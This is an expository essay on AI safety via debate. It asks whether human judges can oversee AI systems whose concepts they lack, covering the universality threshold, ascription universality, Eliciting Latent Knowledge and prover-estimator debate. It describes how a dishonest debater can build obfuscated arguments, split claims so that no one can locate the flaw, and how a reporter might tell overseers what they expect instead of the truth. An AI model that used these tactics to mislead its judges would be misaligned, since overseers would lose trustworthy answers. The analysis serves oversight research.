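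## Whether a minimum level of ability is enough for everything

Premise (3) is that some claims using a concept the judge lacks cannot be broken down into claims the judge can settle. The cake ratings and the light switches don't support it, because people know how the parts of those questions combine. A bolder reply is that no question supports the premise, as long as the judge is above a certain level of ability.

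In a 2018 discussion of belief bias, Irving and colleagues worried that a debater might be unable to talk a judge out of a false statement she already believed. But they thought their PSPACE theorem suggested that there is "some threshold of judge performance" beyond which only the capacity of the AI models would limit debate in practice. They left open whether people are above that threshold.

### A threshold for judges

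In the mathematical models, a judge who can look up a few bits and check one logic gate can already settle every problem that debate can efficiently decide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues identify these problems as the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited hint that depends only on the question's length. But a judge with a fixed amount of memory and no randomness gains nothing from debate.

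Human judges also have biases, which these models leave out. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate could magnify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. If a judge gives up a prejudice when someone points it out, an honest debater can win by doing so, and her verdicts will be fairer than her first thoughts. But if she likes hearing her prejudices confirmed, debaters will learn to confirm them and her verdicts will get worse.

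On this view, debate works with judges above some level of ability and fails with judges below it. The paper calls this "only intuition" and mentions two ways it could be wrong. There may be a wide range of judges for whom debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails. Or the ability required may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. In that case, a judge could be well above the threshold for tax law but unable to settle any question about string theory.

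In *Safety at OpenAI*, the slides for a talk, Irving (2019) called the threshold mostly an educated guess, one that Christiano shared. He also thought people seemed to be close to it, which would be a strange coincidence. To explain this, he pointed out that life evolved slowly for about four billion years before humans took over the world in the last 70,000. If crossing a similar threshold of reasoning ability set off the takeover, we should expect people to be only a little past it, because they have had little time to evolve further.

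This explanation assumes that building a civilisation and judging a debate between superhuman AI systems require similar abilities, but they may not. People built civilisation over thousands of generations and could test most of their ideas in practice, while a judge has to reach a verdict on an argument that a debater may have designed to fool her.

Irving had tried to model the threshold mathematically but had not found a version that satisfied him. He proposed measuring it instead. Experimenters would choose questions with known answers, pay debaters more for a successful lie than for a successful honest argument, and raise the difference until honest debaters started to lose. The difference at that point would indicate how much room for error a judge has.

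Irving's threshold covers morality as well as reasoning, while the universality threshold covers only the ability to work things out. Someone above the universality threshold could therefore still be a terrible judge, for example if he followed every argument perfectly but refused to accept the ones that offended him. But if people are above it, it is much harder to see how premise (3) could be true of them.

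### A billion years of study

Rohin Shah used this idea against Hobbhahn's suggestion that some concepts might be too hard for people in principle. He asked Hobbhahn to imagine spending a billion years on one of an AI system's concepts. Hobbhahn could look at every step by which the system had reached the concept, and work out what each step added and how they all combined. Shah did not believe that a person would still fail to understand the concept after that.

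Shah argued that if the person would succeed, there is probably a huge debate tree that leads to the right answer. The tree might contain 2<sup>1000</sup> claims. Nobody could read it all, but a debate only has to follow one path through it. Hobbhahn asked whether it mattered that someone could understand a concept after the heat death of the universe. Shah said it did, because debate might then recover the answer without anyone doing all the reasoning. He compared this with chess, where a beginner can learn who wins by watching a single game between two perfect players.

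The chess example works only if the players are perfect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework for debate assumed an honest debater could simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. A debater with less computing power might not find the right path through Shah's tree, even if it exists.

Suppose the debaters can find it. A billion years is about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, so they would need only 55 halvings to narrow a dispute about the student's reasoning to a single second.

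Even when the judge reaches the disputed second, she may not be able to check what the student did in it. It might be in year 400 million, when the student concludes that one statement follows from another. If the student kept notes in which each line follows from a few earlier lines by a familiar rule, the judge can check the line even if she doesn't know what the words mean, as in the dispute about functors. But the student may have spent the first 400 million years learning to see connections that nobody sees today. The judge may then be unable to make sense of a step that the student finds obvious.

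### Teaching quantum physics to a dog

Hobbhahn gave a better example than the person from 1800 when he asked whether anyone could teach a dog quantum physics, even with unlimited time and resources.

Shah thought it might be possible to teach a dog quantum physics over a billion years. A teacher might get the dog to communicate, then to use language, build complex concepts out of simple ones and apply logic. The teacher could then explain quantum physics as they would to a person. But Shah agreed that debate with dogs as judges would not work, because dogs as they are now are below the universality threshold. He conceded that people might be below it too, in which case AI systems could know things that people would never understand, however much time they had.

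The dog that finishes this course may not be the judge that started it. Dogs rarely live beyond 15 years, so the teacher would need either an immortal dog or a very long line of descendants. With descendants, the teacher would probably end up breeding the dogs that were best at language. The result would be a different kind of animal, whose abilities would not be evidence of what the original dog could learn.

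The immortal dog is more plausibly the same judge, since it has only been taught. Because teaching counts as part of the debate, quantum physics would be beyond this dog only in practice. But then Shah's argument about the billion-year student should also apply to the dog. If the dog could eventually come to understand quantum physics, there is a tree of arguments that would get it to that point, and a debate could follow one path through that tree in an afternoon. Shah accepts that such a debate would fail.

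A debate with a dog as the judge would fail because the dog cannot check any step until it has had the lessons that make it able to judge. A debate can leave out the branches that nobody disputes, but it would still have to include those lessons.

The argument about people has the same gap. Even if a person could understand a concept after a billion years, a short debate would work only if she could already check the steps. Shah thinks people can, presumably because they already have the language, complex concepts and logic that the dog would have to learn. That may be right, but judging might also require an ability that people lack. A being with that ability could believe that we might gain it after a billion years of lessons but are useless as judges until then, just as Shah believes about dogs. Shah's argument therefore depends on people already being above the threshold, and cannot show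 that they are.

### Imitating an AI system step by step

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving give a different argument, based on the theory of computation. Their argument concerns a version of debate they designed for questions where a plan exists but following it would take too many human judgments.

Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what is left. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires judgment. In the debate, Alice carries out the plan, predicting what a person would decide about each study, and the judge rules only on the step that Bob disputes.

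If the plan has $T$ steps, an honest debater needs at most about $T \log T$ steps of computation, however much the dishonest debater uses. The number of questions the judge has to answer stays the same as $T$ grows. But these results assume that a person can judge each step. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider the objection that some of an AI system's work might not divide into such steps.

They reply with the extended Church–Turing thesis. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. According to the thesis, it can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, so $n$ steps might become $n^2$ or $n^3$. They argue that human judgment and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so a human way of doing the AI system's computation should be only polynomially slower. They accept that it could still be much too long to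 use.

Quantum computers may be an exception to the extended thesis, because some tasks seem to take exponentially longer on an ordinary computer. But an ordinary computer can still do anything a quantum computer can if it has enough time and memory.

A more serious problem is that even if human judgment is a computation, the thesis implies only that a Turing machine can imitate a person, not that a person can imitate a Turing machine. A thermostat's behaviour is also a computation, but a thermostat can't imitate an AI system.

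People, unlike dogs, can carry out any program by hand if they have enough paper and time. The argument depends on this fact, which also underlies Deutsch's comparison of people with universal computers. One precise meaning of the universality threshold is therefore the ability to follow simple rules reliably and store the results.

A long calculation has to be done on paper, because nobody can keep all of it in mind. In a debate, the transcript can serve as the paper, as long as the judge reads it correctly and nobody has altered it.

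People easily meet this standard, but so do some things that understand nothing. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. With a suitable starting pattern and a large enough grid, it can run any program. The standard is therefore too low to show what a person can understand.

### What the steps show

Suppose an AI system says a reactor design is safe. It reached that answer through an enormous number of multiplications and additions. If Bob denies that the calculation produces the answer "safe", he and Alice can narrow the dispute to one multiplication, which the judge can check.

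But Bob can accept every multiplication and still say that the system's answer, "safe", is wrong. Alice then has to explain why the calculation is a good guide to whether reactors are safe, and her explanation may depend on the concept the judge lacks. The Church–Turing argument shows how to break down a claim about what a program outputs, but premise (3) also covers claims that the output is true.

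Someone could try to close this gap by simulating Shah's student. If a brain is a computation, the debaters could argue about what the judge would conclude after a billion years of study. She could settle that argument by checking one step of the simulation, even if she understood nothing the simulated student had learned. In principle, the debaters would then not have to teach a human judge the concepts, though this would not work with a dog.

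Nobody knows how to simulate a person's brain, so the judge would need some other reason to think the simulation was faithful. She would also have to trust her older self. A billion years of study might make her wiser, or it might leave her with strange beliefs she would reject today. And the simulation cannot help with a concept she would still fail to grasp after all that study.

Brown-Cohen and Irving assume that premise (3) is false, so their mathematical results cannot be evidence against it. One version of their model has two black boxes that answer questions. One represents human judgment and the other represents what the AI system has learned, and the AI box can answer some questions for which the human box returns only "I don't know". They acknowledge that if the AI box is much more powerful, there may be no hope of doing anything interesting with the human box alone. To make progress,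 they assume that a program can reproduce any answer from the AI box by asking the human box a larger number of questions. This contradicts premise (3), but making the assumption is a reasonable way to study what follows from it.

### Knowing what the program knows

Paul Christiano, who developed the debate proposal with Irving and Amodei, asked in *Towards formalizing universality* whether there are "kinds of reasoning that work but which humans fundamentally can't understand". He tried to define what it would mean for no such reasoning to exist.

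Suppose a system $A$ answers questions about a computation $C$. For example, $A$ could be a debate with a human judge, and $C$ could be a program that forecasts the weather. Roughly, Christiano wants $A$ to know everything that $C$ knows. The first difficulty is that a program has no obvious beliefs.

Christiano finds out what $A$ believes by asking it. If $A$ answers that rain is 70% likely, that is its belief. For $C$, he allows any reasonable way of inferring beliefs from what the program does, which he calls ascribing beliefs to it. For example, if a chess program gives up a knight to save its queen, we can assume it is trying to win and infer that it values queens above knights. He does not claim that any one method is correct, so he requires $A$ to do at least as well as the beliefs that $C$ has under *every* reasonable method. Including a silly method does not make this requirement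 harder to meet, because the beliefs it produces will not be accurate enough to be worth knowing.

One reader objected that behaviour alone cannot reveal beliefs, because we also have to assume how rational the system is. Christiano's definition reduces the problem by covering many assumptions at once, but he still has to say which are reasonable. He admits that he can only give examples of reasonable ones, and calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

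Next, he has to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. Requiring $A$'s estimate always to be closer to the truth would be too strict, because true information sometimes makes an estimate worse. For example, a positive medical test should make a doctor more confident that the patient is ill, even if the patient turns out to be healthy.

So Christiano defines the comparison from the point of view of a third party, who might be the engineer deciding whether to trust the debate. Let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the engineer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}_A$ for those of $A$ and $\mathbb{E}_C$ for those ascribed to $C$. From the engineer's point of view, $A$ dominates $C$ if

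$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_A, \mathbb{E}_C)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_A[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_A, \mathbb{E}_C)\big]$$

for every quantity $X$ that stays within fixed limits and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of expectations. In words, whatever the engineer learns about what $A$ and $C$ expect, her best estimate of $X$ is whatever she expects $A$'s estimate to be.

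For example, let $X$ be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. The engineer learns that $A$ gives a 70% chance of rain and $C$ gives 20%. If $A$ dominates $C$, she should also say 70%. If learning $C$'s estimate would lower hers to 50%, she must think $C$ reflects something that the debate did not.

No single system could dominate every program, since there is always a more sophisticated program. Christiano therefore lets the system $A$ grow with the program $C$, for instance by allowing a longer debate about a more complex program. He calls a family of such systems *ascription universal* if, for every program $C$, the version of $A$ matched to $C$ dominates $C$. Ideally, $A$ would need only slightly more computing power than $C$.

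One of his examples shows why this would be useful. Suppose $C$ designs a computer with a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker take control. If the backdoor would work, the conclusions of a debate that dominates $C$ must account for it, so nobody could use $C$'s knowledge to mount an attack that the debate had not covered.

### Whose point of view

The definition relies on the engineer's point of view, which makes it usable but limits what it can establish. $A$ has to know everything the engineer knows, because otherwise she would sometimes prefer her own estimate to $A$'s. Christiano points out that a debate he judged himself might be universal from his point of view, but one judged by Alice could be only if he believed she knew everything he knew. He regards this as a flaw and hopes someone will replace the definition with one based on justified belief, which philosophers have struggled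 to define.

He accepts that dominance is not a guarantee. It means that the engineer does not expect $C$ to trick the debate, and she could be wrong. He thinks this is good enough, because people worry about AI safety when they have reason to expect danger, and they no longer need to worry if a method removes that reason.

A reader questioned whether the expectations of someone who knows less than we do should reassure us. Christiano replied that if you became convinced that someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI system to be safe, you should be fairly happy, even though the system might still cause a disaster that any chemist would have seen coming.

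That reply is less comforting when the concept is beyond everyone. Everyone would then be in the position of the person who knows little chemistry, with no chemists to warn them. The definition can still be useful, because $X$ can be an observable consequence of something nobody can describe. The engineer might have no concept of what is wrong with a reactor and still have a well-defined expectation about whether it will explode. But she can base that expectation only on the connections she can see between what $C$ does and what happens to the reactor.

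### Methods that just work

Christiano thinks some programs would be fairly easy to dominate. Suppose a computer searches for a program that predicts past events and finds one that reasons from a few general rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". Debaters could state the rules and show that they fit the past data. If the rules fit well enough, the judge has good reason to believe them and can follow the program's deductions.

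It would be harder if the program simulated a room atom by atom. Alice and Bob might be in the room, and the program's output could depend on what they are doing, but nothing in the simulation is labelled "Alice". Someone would have to find a rule connecting patterns of atoms to people. Christiano hopes finding such a rule would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

For a more alien example, he describes a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a table of numbers. Each row and column stands for a statement, and the number where they meet is supposed to be the probability that both statements are true. The table must obey certain rules. For instance, if statements 1 and 2 together imply statement 3, the number for 1 and 2 can't be larger than the number for 1 and 3. Among all the tables that obey the rules, the program picks the one that maximises the logarithm of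 the determinant, then reads the forecast off one corner.

People could easily check whether the forecasts were good. They would struggle with the rest of the table, because they would have to work out what each row stood for and whether to trust it. One row might track a financial-crash warning sign that economists have no name for.

There is an argument for why this method should produce accurate tables, but Christiano does not think a judge could depend on having it. The argument might be much harder to find than the program, and a version that people could understand might be much longer than the program. He also doesn't expect every successful method to have a clear argument in its favour. This last point is the closest he comes to premise (3), since debaters cannot break down an argument that does not exist.

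He suggests instead that people learn from the program's success by searching for a meaning for each row that makes sense of the rules and explains why the forecasts came true. In a debate, Alice could propose that row 57 tracks bank lending, and Bob could look for a year when the row rose and lending fell. Christiano calls his discussion speculative, but it left him more optimistic that a careful reasoner could manage this. He is also fairly hopeful about AI systems that design other AI systems, because anyone who understood the designer would understand its reasons for trusting the design. He remains much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

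Irving looked for a way to bring such reasoning into a debate directly. His example is someone who says it will rain tomorrow because, from past experience, it feels like rain. Alice could say that a model trained on a particular set of past days predicts rain, and Bob could challenge any of the days in the set. The judge would not need to know why the prediction works, but she would have to trust this kind of training. Irving also says the method as he stated it would take an impractical amount of computing.

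A record of success is also evidence mainly about questions like those it covers. If the stock market program has been right for a thousand days, the judge has good reason to trust its prediction for tomorrow. She has much less reason to trust row 57, unless someone can check separately whether row 57 has been right.

### Skills that people cannot take apart

Some human abilities raise the same problem as the alien program. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano discusses an example from Wei Dai. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples may be able to translate a sentence without being able to explain how they did it or access the parts of the skill.

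Christiano was interested in dividing questions among many people, for security, so that each would see only a small piece. A long and clever argument might persuade a person to sabotage the work, while a very simple question probably could not. But nobody would see a whole sentence, so the translations would get worse. After enough division, the group might know no French and be able to offer only advice such as consulting a dictionary.

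Debate does not require breaking a question into pieces this small. If Alice says that "tu me manques" means "I miss you" and Bob says it means "you miss me", a judge who knows no French can look at the whole sentence, a grammar book and film scenes in which people say it. She would have more trouble judging whether a remark sounds affectionate or faintly rude, because a native speaker might hear the difference at once but be unable to point to anything that would show it to her.

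Christiano proposes accepting these losses and asks whether what remains would still be universal. He imagines a person who can answer only the billion most common questions, and enough copies of this person to work together on any problem. The group would lack much knowledge, but it might recover some of it by consulting experts and reference books. If such a group could become arbitrarily intelligent, then a giant table of human answers to simple questions, used enough times, could produce any amount of sophisticated reasoning.

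He observed that if people are universal, such a table must exist, because it could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. He did not show that people are universal or that a table small enough to be useful would work, and he thought finding one would require a better understanding of intelligence than anyone had.

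## When the argument a judge could follow is too long to use

If people are above the universality threshold, debaters can always break a claim down into claims a human judge can settle. In that case, premise (3) is false, but (3′) may still be true because the breakdown may be too long to use.

### What translation costs

An AI system might reach a conclusion in 1,000 steps using its own concepts. A judge who lacks those concepts needs an explanation of each step, and the explanations may need explaining too. Even if the Church–Turing argument is correct and the judge's version is only polynomially longer, it can still be too long to use. If its length is the cube of the original's, it has a billion steps. A debater writing 100 steps a second would finish the original in ten seconds and the judge's version in nearly four months, and training takes many debates.

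*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason to expect gaps like this. An AI system may have learned shortcuts from its training data that let it answer in a few steps, while an argument without those shortcuts might be about as long as the training data.

The judge would not have to read the whole argument. In the debate about caffeine, she ruled only on the step that Bob disputed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this kind of debate "doubly-efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. Bob can find a fault if there is one, because Alice writes out every step in terms simple enough for him to check. But both debaters have to work through all of it, so a billion steps is still too many.

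### Unfolding one step at a time

Brown-Cohen and Irving's model with two black boxes suggests a way to avoid most of this work. One box represents the AI system, and the other, weaker box represents human judgment. The debaters can replace any answer from the AI box with a series of questions to the human box, so they can expand an argument a little at a time.

Suppose each of the 1,000 original steps unfolds into 1,000 simpler steps, and each of those into 1,000 steps the judge can check. That makes a billion checkable steps, but Alice starts by writing out only the original 1,000. Bob disputes one, and Alice unfolds it. He disputes one of the new steps, and she unfolds that. By the time the judge checks a single step, Alice has written 3,000, which takes her half a minute.

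If debaters could always do this, (3′) would be false for arguments like this one, however long the judge's version was. But Bob has to know which step to dispute. When Alice wrote out everything in the judge's terms, he could check each step himself. Now the mistake may be in the part she has not written out, and the stronger box may return "I don't know" when he asks about it.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

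Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters can exploit this weakness. In their tests with human debaters and judges, a debater defending a false answer could often construct an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can locate it.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. No known method would find those primes on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. But a quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For instance, if a number $n$ is prime, then $2^n - 2$ is divisible by $n$. For 9, this gives 510, which is not divisible by 9, so we know that 9 is not prime without using its factor 3.

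Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob runs a test like this and knows that she is wrong. To defend her answer, Alice only has to rule out prime factors up to the square root of the number. She picks a number $X$ in that range and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
2. It has none from $X$ up to the square root.

One of these is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range and find the smaller prime after about a thousand answers. Instead he has to guess, and if he picks the true claim, everything Alice says from then on can be true. After ten rounds of splitting, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having picked the false claim every time.

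Checking steps at random is not much better. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking ten steps at random finds the flaw 1% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it requires checking 950 steps. If those ten checks find no flaw, a judge who started out thinking the argument was as likely to be sound as to contain one flaw should be only 50.25% confident that it is sound.

The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever Bob says the argument has a flaw he can't find, because a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. A judge who believes him will reject true answers that need long arguments, and one who doesn't will accept obfuscated arguments.

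Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA example would fool a judge. Bob could explain that checking the proof behind his test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in his argument is stronger evidence that it is right than failing to find one in Alice's. But the same trick works for claims where the difference is harder to see. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a drug is safe, and neither debater knows whether the liver breaks it down. She says that the liver breaks it down, and that if it does, the drug is safe. Exactly one of these claims is false, since logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. She can split each claim the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

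The researchers could construct arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying. They also partly wrote out some honest arguments for comparison. Each already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written, and the two sides' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

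This is good evidence that people can write such arguments, but weaker evidence about how hard the flaws are to find. Barnes said they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. AI debaters might be better than people at finding flaws, but might also be better at hiding them.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that exploring a small part of an enormous argument was not a reliable way for debaters with limited computing power to justify it. They came to expect that they could trust an argument only if random checks could reveal errors in it, either because the argument was short enough or because many steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to be false.

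### When better concepts help find the flaw

An expert's concepts can make an argument short, but the short argument doesn't help a judge who lacks those concepts. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of many things they could not prove to a layperson with 90% confidence in any reasonable time. An argument the layperson could follow may also have a completely different structure from the expert's own reasoning, in which case the expert may be no better than anyone else at finding a flaw in it.

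Whether the expert can find the flaw depends on whether the expert's concepts apply to the parts of the long argument as well as to its conclusion. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how fast a roller coaster car will be going after a drop of 20 metres, ignoring friction. The judge has no concept of energy, but she can work out how much a car speeds up over one short stretch of track. Alice therefore divides the track into 1,000 stretches and gets an answer of 25 metres per second. Bob knows from the conservation of energy that the right answer is about 20. He can also use it to work out the right speed at any point along the track, so he can check Alice's speed at the halfway point and tell which half contains her mistake. After ten rounds of halving, the judge has only one stretch to check.

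The test for primes doesn't help Bob in this way, because it shows only that RSA-2048 has a factor, not where it is. So (3′) is much more plausible for RSA-2048 than for the roller coaster, although both arguments are long and Bob knows the right answer in both cases.

Even if Bob could find any flaw in Alice's argument, the judge might not know that he could. Suppose Alice gives a sound argument and Bob insists that it has a flaw he can't find. Alice may know from experience that flaws in arguments like hers are easy to spot, so his failure to find one is good evidence that none exists. But she may not be able to convey that experience to the judge.

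A reader suggested that the debaters debate whether an argument looks obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for suspicion would be hard to defend. For example, a physicist might say only that, after solving many problems, she feels one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner.

### Knowing from examples

Barnes and Christiano suggest there are broadly two ways to know something: by reasoning step by step, as in a mathematical proof, and by learning from data and generalising to new cases. Debate is designed for step-by-step reasoning. Barnes thinks debate probably doesn't work very well for supervising knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data.

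Suppose an experienced nurse looks at a newborn and says he is becoming seriously ill, although his temperature, pulse and blood tests are normal. She can't say how she knows, but she has cared for 5,000 babies and is usually right. Is there a step-by-step argument for what she knows?

There may be a medical reason. Perhaps an infection is changing the baby's circulation, which slightly alters the colour of his skin. But this is not the nurse's reason, and she may not know enough physiology to check it. She would then be in the same position as Bob with RSA-2048, confident of the answer but unable to find a flaw in a long argument against it.

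Another argument would go through the 5,000 babies one at a time and show that the ones who looked like this baby became ill. That would be a very long argument of the kind (3′) describes. But it relies on the claim that this baby looks like those babies, and a judge who can't see the resemblance could study all 5,000 records and still not be able to settle that claim. For her, the problem is premise (3), not the length of the argument.

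The debaters could try to find out what the nurse is responding to. If they discovered that skin colour and breathing rhythm together predict illness as accurately as she does, the judge could measure both. Some skills may reduce to a short list like this. But the nurse's judgment might depend on thousands of slight differences that have no names, and the debaters might not be able to turn them into concepts the judge can use.

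A translator's skill raises the same difficulty. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* thought that one of the worst cases might be an AI system that had learned translation from text in a single language, because it would have no examples of translations to show the judge. But the commenter thought a liar would soon run into contradictions. If Alice falsely says that a word means "river", Bob can look for sentences in which that meaning makes no sense. The judge could use this evidence without learning to translate. Disputes about tone, like the one over the French remark, would still be hard to settle.

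Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that AI systems are more likely to surpass people by learning facts about the world than through greater computing power. One of their examples is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They think it does well on what looks like an extremely hard computational problem because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. If they are right, much of what people would want to learn from AI debaters is the kind of knowledge that Barnes thinks debate handles badly.

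Debaters also have to learn which arguments prove an answer to the judge, and a few wrong verdicts can lead them to make many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if the judge is always right, but every learner makes at least on the order of $d \times k$ mistakes if the judge is wrong $k$ times. These problems are worst cases, but a judge who lacks a concept is likely to give some wrong verdicts even when the debaters do their best to explain.

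### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined knowledge that doesn't match human concepts in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of a camera, the system might know the diamond was gone, but a person watching the screen would think it was safe.

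To find out what the system knows, people could train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would reward it for answering correctly in cases where they were sure of the answer. But this would equally reward a reporter that translates what the system knows into an answer and one that predicts what a person watching the screen would believe. The two disagree only when the person is wrong, and people can't label those cases correctly.

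Finding the honest reporter would be easier if some part of the system represented the diamond. But the system might represent the room in terms of atoms, or something no human has a concept of. Translating would then require deciding which of the system's internal states count as "the diamond is still there", including in situations people had never considered.

Christiano and his co-authors considered using methods such as debate to help people understand the system's concepts. They objected that training might find useful concepts with much less effort than people would need to find them through science, even with AI help. An explanation of the vault might therefore exist but take far more effort to find than it took to train the system. This would make (3′) true even if the finished explanation were short, because the debaters would still have to find it.

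### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

In 2024 Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob test whether Alice could know what she claimed. In the RSA example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product had a factor in a certain range. If she couldn't answer, the judge would have reason to doubt her claims about similar ranges for RSA-2048. But Alice might say "I don't know" about Bob's number and still claim to know about RSA-2048. Bob would have to show that the two problems were equally hard, and Brown-Cohen and Irving did not know how to make this work. For some other problems, creating a convincing example with a known answer is too hard.

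*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first released in 2025, takes a different approach. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, who breaks claims down, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each part is to be true. Simplified slightly, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the right answer is "yes". Alice earns a small reward to the extent that he agrees with her.
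2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together, these imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
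5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, the judge settles the remaining claim, and the debaters compare Bob's probability with the verdict.

Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that every range is empty. Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor, and he gives each range a 10% chance of being that one. Alice has to find a range for which his estimate is badly wrong. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose an empty range, where he is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that range into ten more, he can lower his estimate for each to 1%. She gains very little because she can't find the flaw in her argument any better than he can.

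The main theorem guarantees an honest Alice a minimum average reward, whatever Bob does, if she can break the question down in a "stable" way and answer every subclaim. It also shows that for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who keeps her average reward low if she often gives wrong answers. Training that reaches the right equilibrium should therefore produce an Alice who answers almost all questions correctly. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the theorem's original definition of stability.

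The theorem has practical limitations. The proof that a suitable Bob exists uses a procedure that requires the right answers, so nobody could use it to build him. The proof also does not show that ordinary training would find him. The bound on his size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split, which is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten.

### Why long, fragile arguments still fail

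A breakdown is stable if small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. More exactly, suppose each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, however the errors depend on one another. The breakdown is $\rho$-stable if

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A low $\rho$ means that no small set of errors can overturn the conclusion. A sound 1,000-step argument that needs every step to be true has a $\rho$ of 1,000. A dishonest Bob can claim that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 percentage points on each step, so Alice can't gain much by challenging him. An honest Alice with this argument does little better than a dishonest Alice with an obfuscated one.

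This is why Barnes, who praised the formal work, said it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She and Christiano had wanted a way to tell true arguments from obfuscated ones. Refusing to trust any argument that might be obfuscated stops dishonest debaters from winning with such arguments, but it also rejects the true answers that depend on long, fragile arguments. She did not think the new method solved the examples in their 2020 post. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that the method can reject true answers even when both debaters know they are true.

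Li and colleagues found a simpler method for the same set of problems. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and they debate that subclaim next. He needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims but doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Honesty is guaranteed to be each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every individual question, not just on average.

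In their example, a claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it. The table compares this claim, for 99 papers, with an argument that needs all 99 of its parts to be true. The last column assumes that the debaters break claims down in the same way three times before the judge decides.

| Alice's argument | Errors that would overturn it | $\rho$ | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one debate |
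|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | about 4 | about 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 parts are true | 1 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

With the first argument, 191 debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching a lie. With the last, Bob would need about 2.9 million debates, so checking all 970,299 final claims would be quicker.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, learning about it only by asking questions. If every breakdown of a question has a high $\rho$ at each level, the number of checks must grow roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of levels. This is the best theoretical support for (3′), because it shows that cleverer rules alone would not make these arguments usable. Researchers might get around the limit by exploiting something about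 how people make judgments, or Alice's own limited computing power. Li and colleagues doubt that the best-known mathematical techniques for opening a black box would work on human judgment.

The limit also depends on which arguments are available, because a question with a long, fragile argument may also have a robust one that nobody has found yet. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters might use Lean proofs for mathematical claims, where every step often has to be right, and probabilities for claims that rest on lots of noisy evidence. Neither method would cover fragile arguments about things nobody knows how to formalise, such as whether a tenancy agreement is fair.

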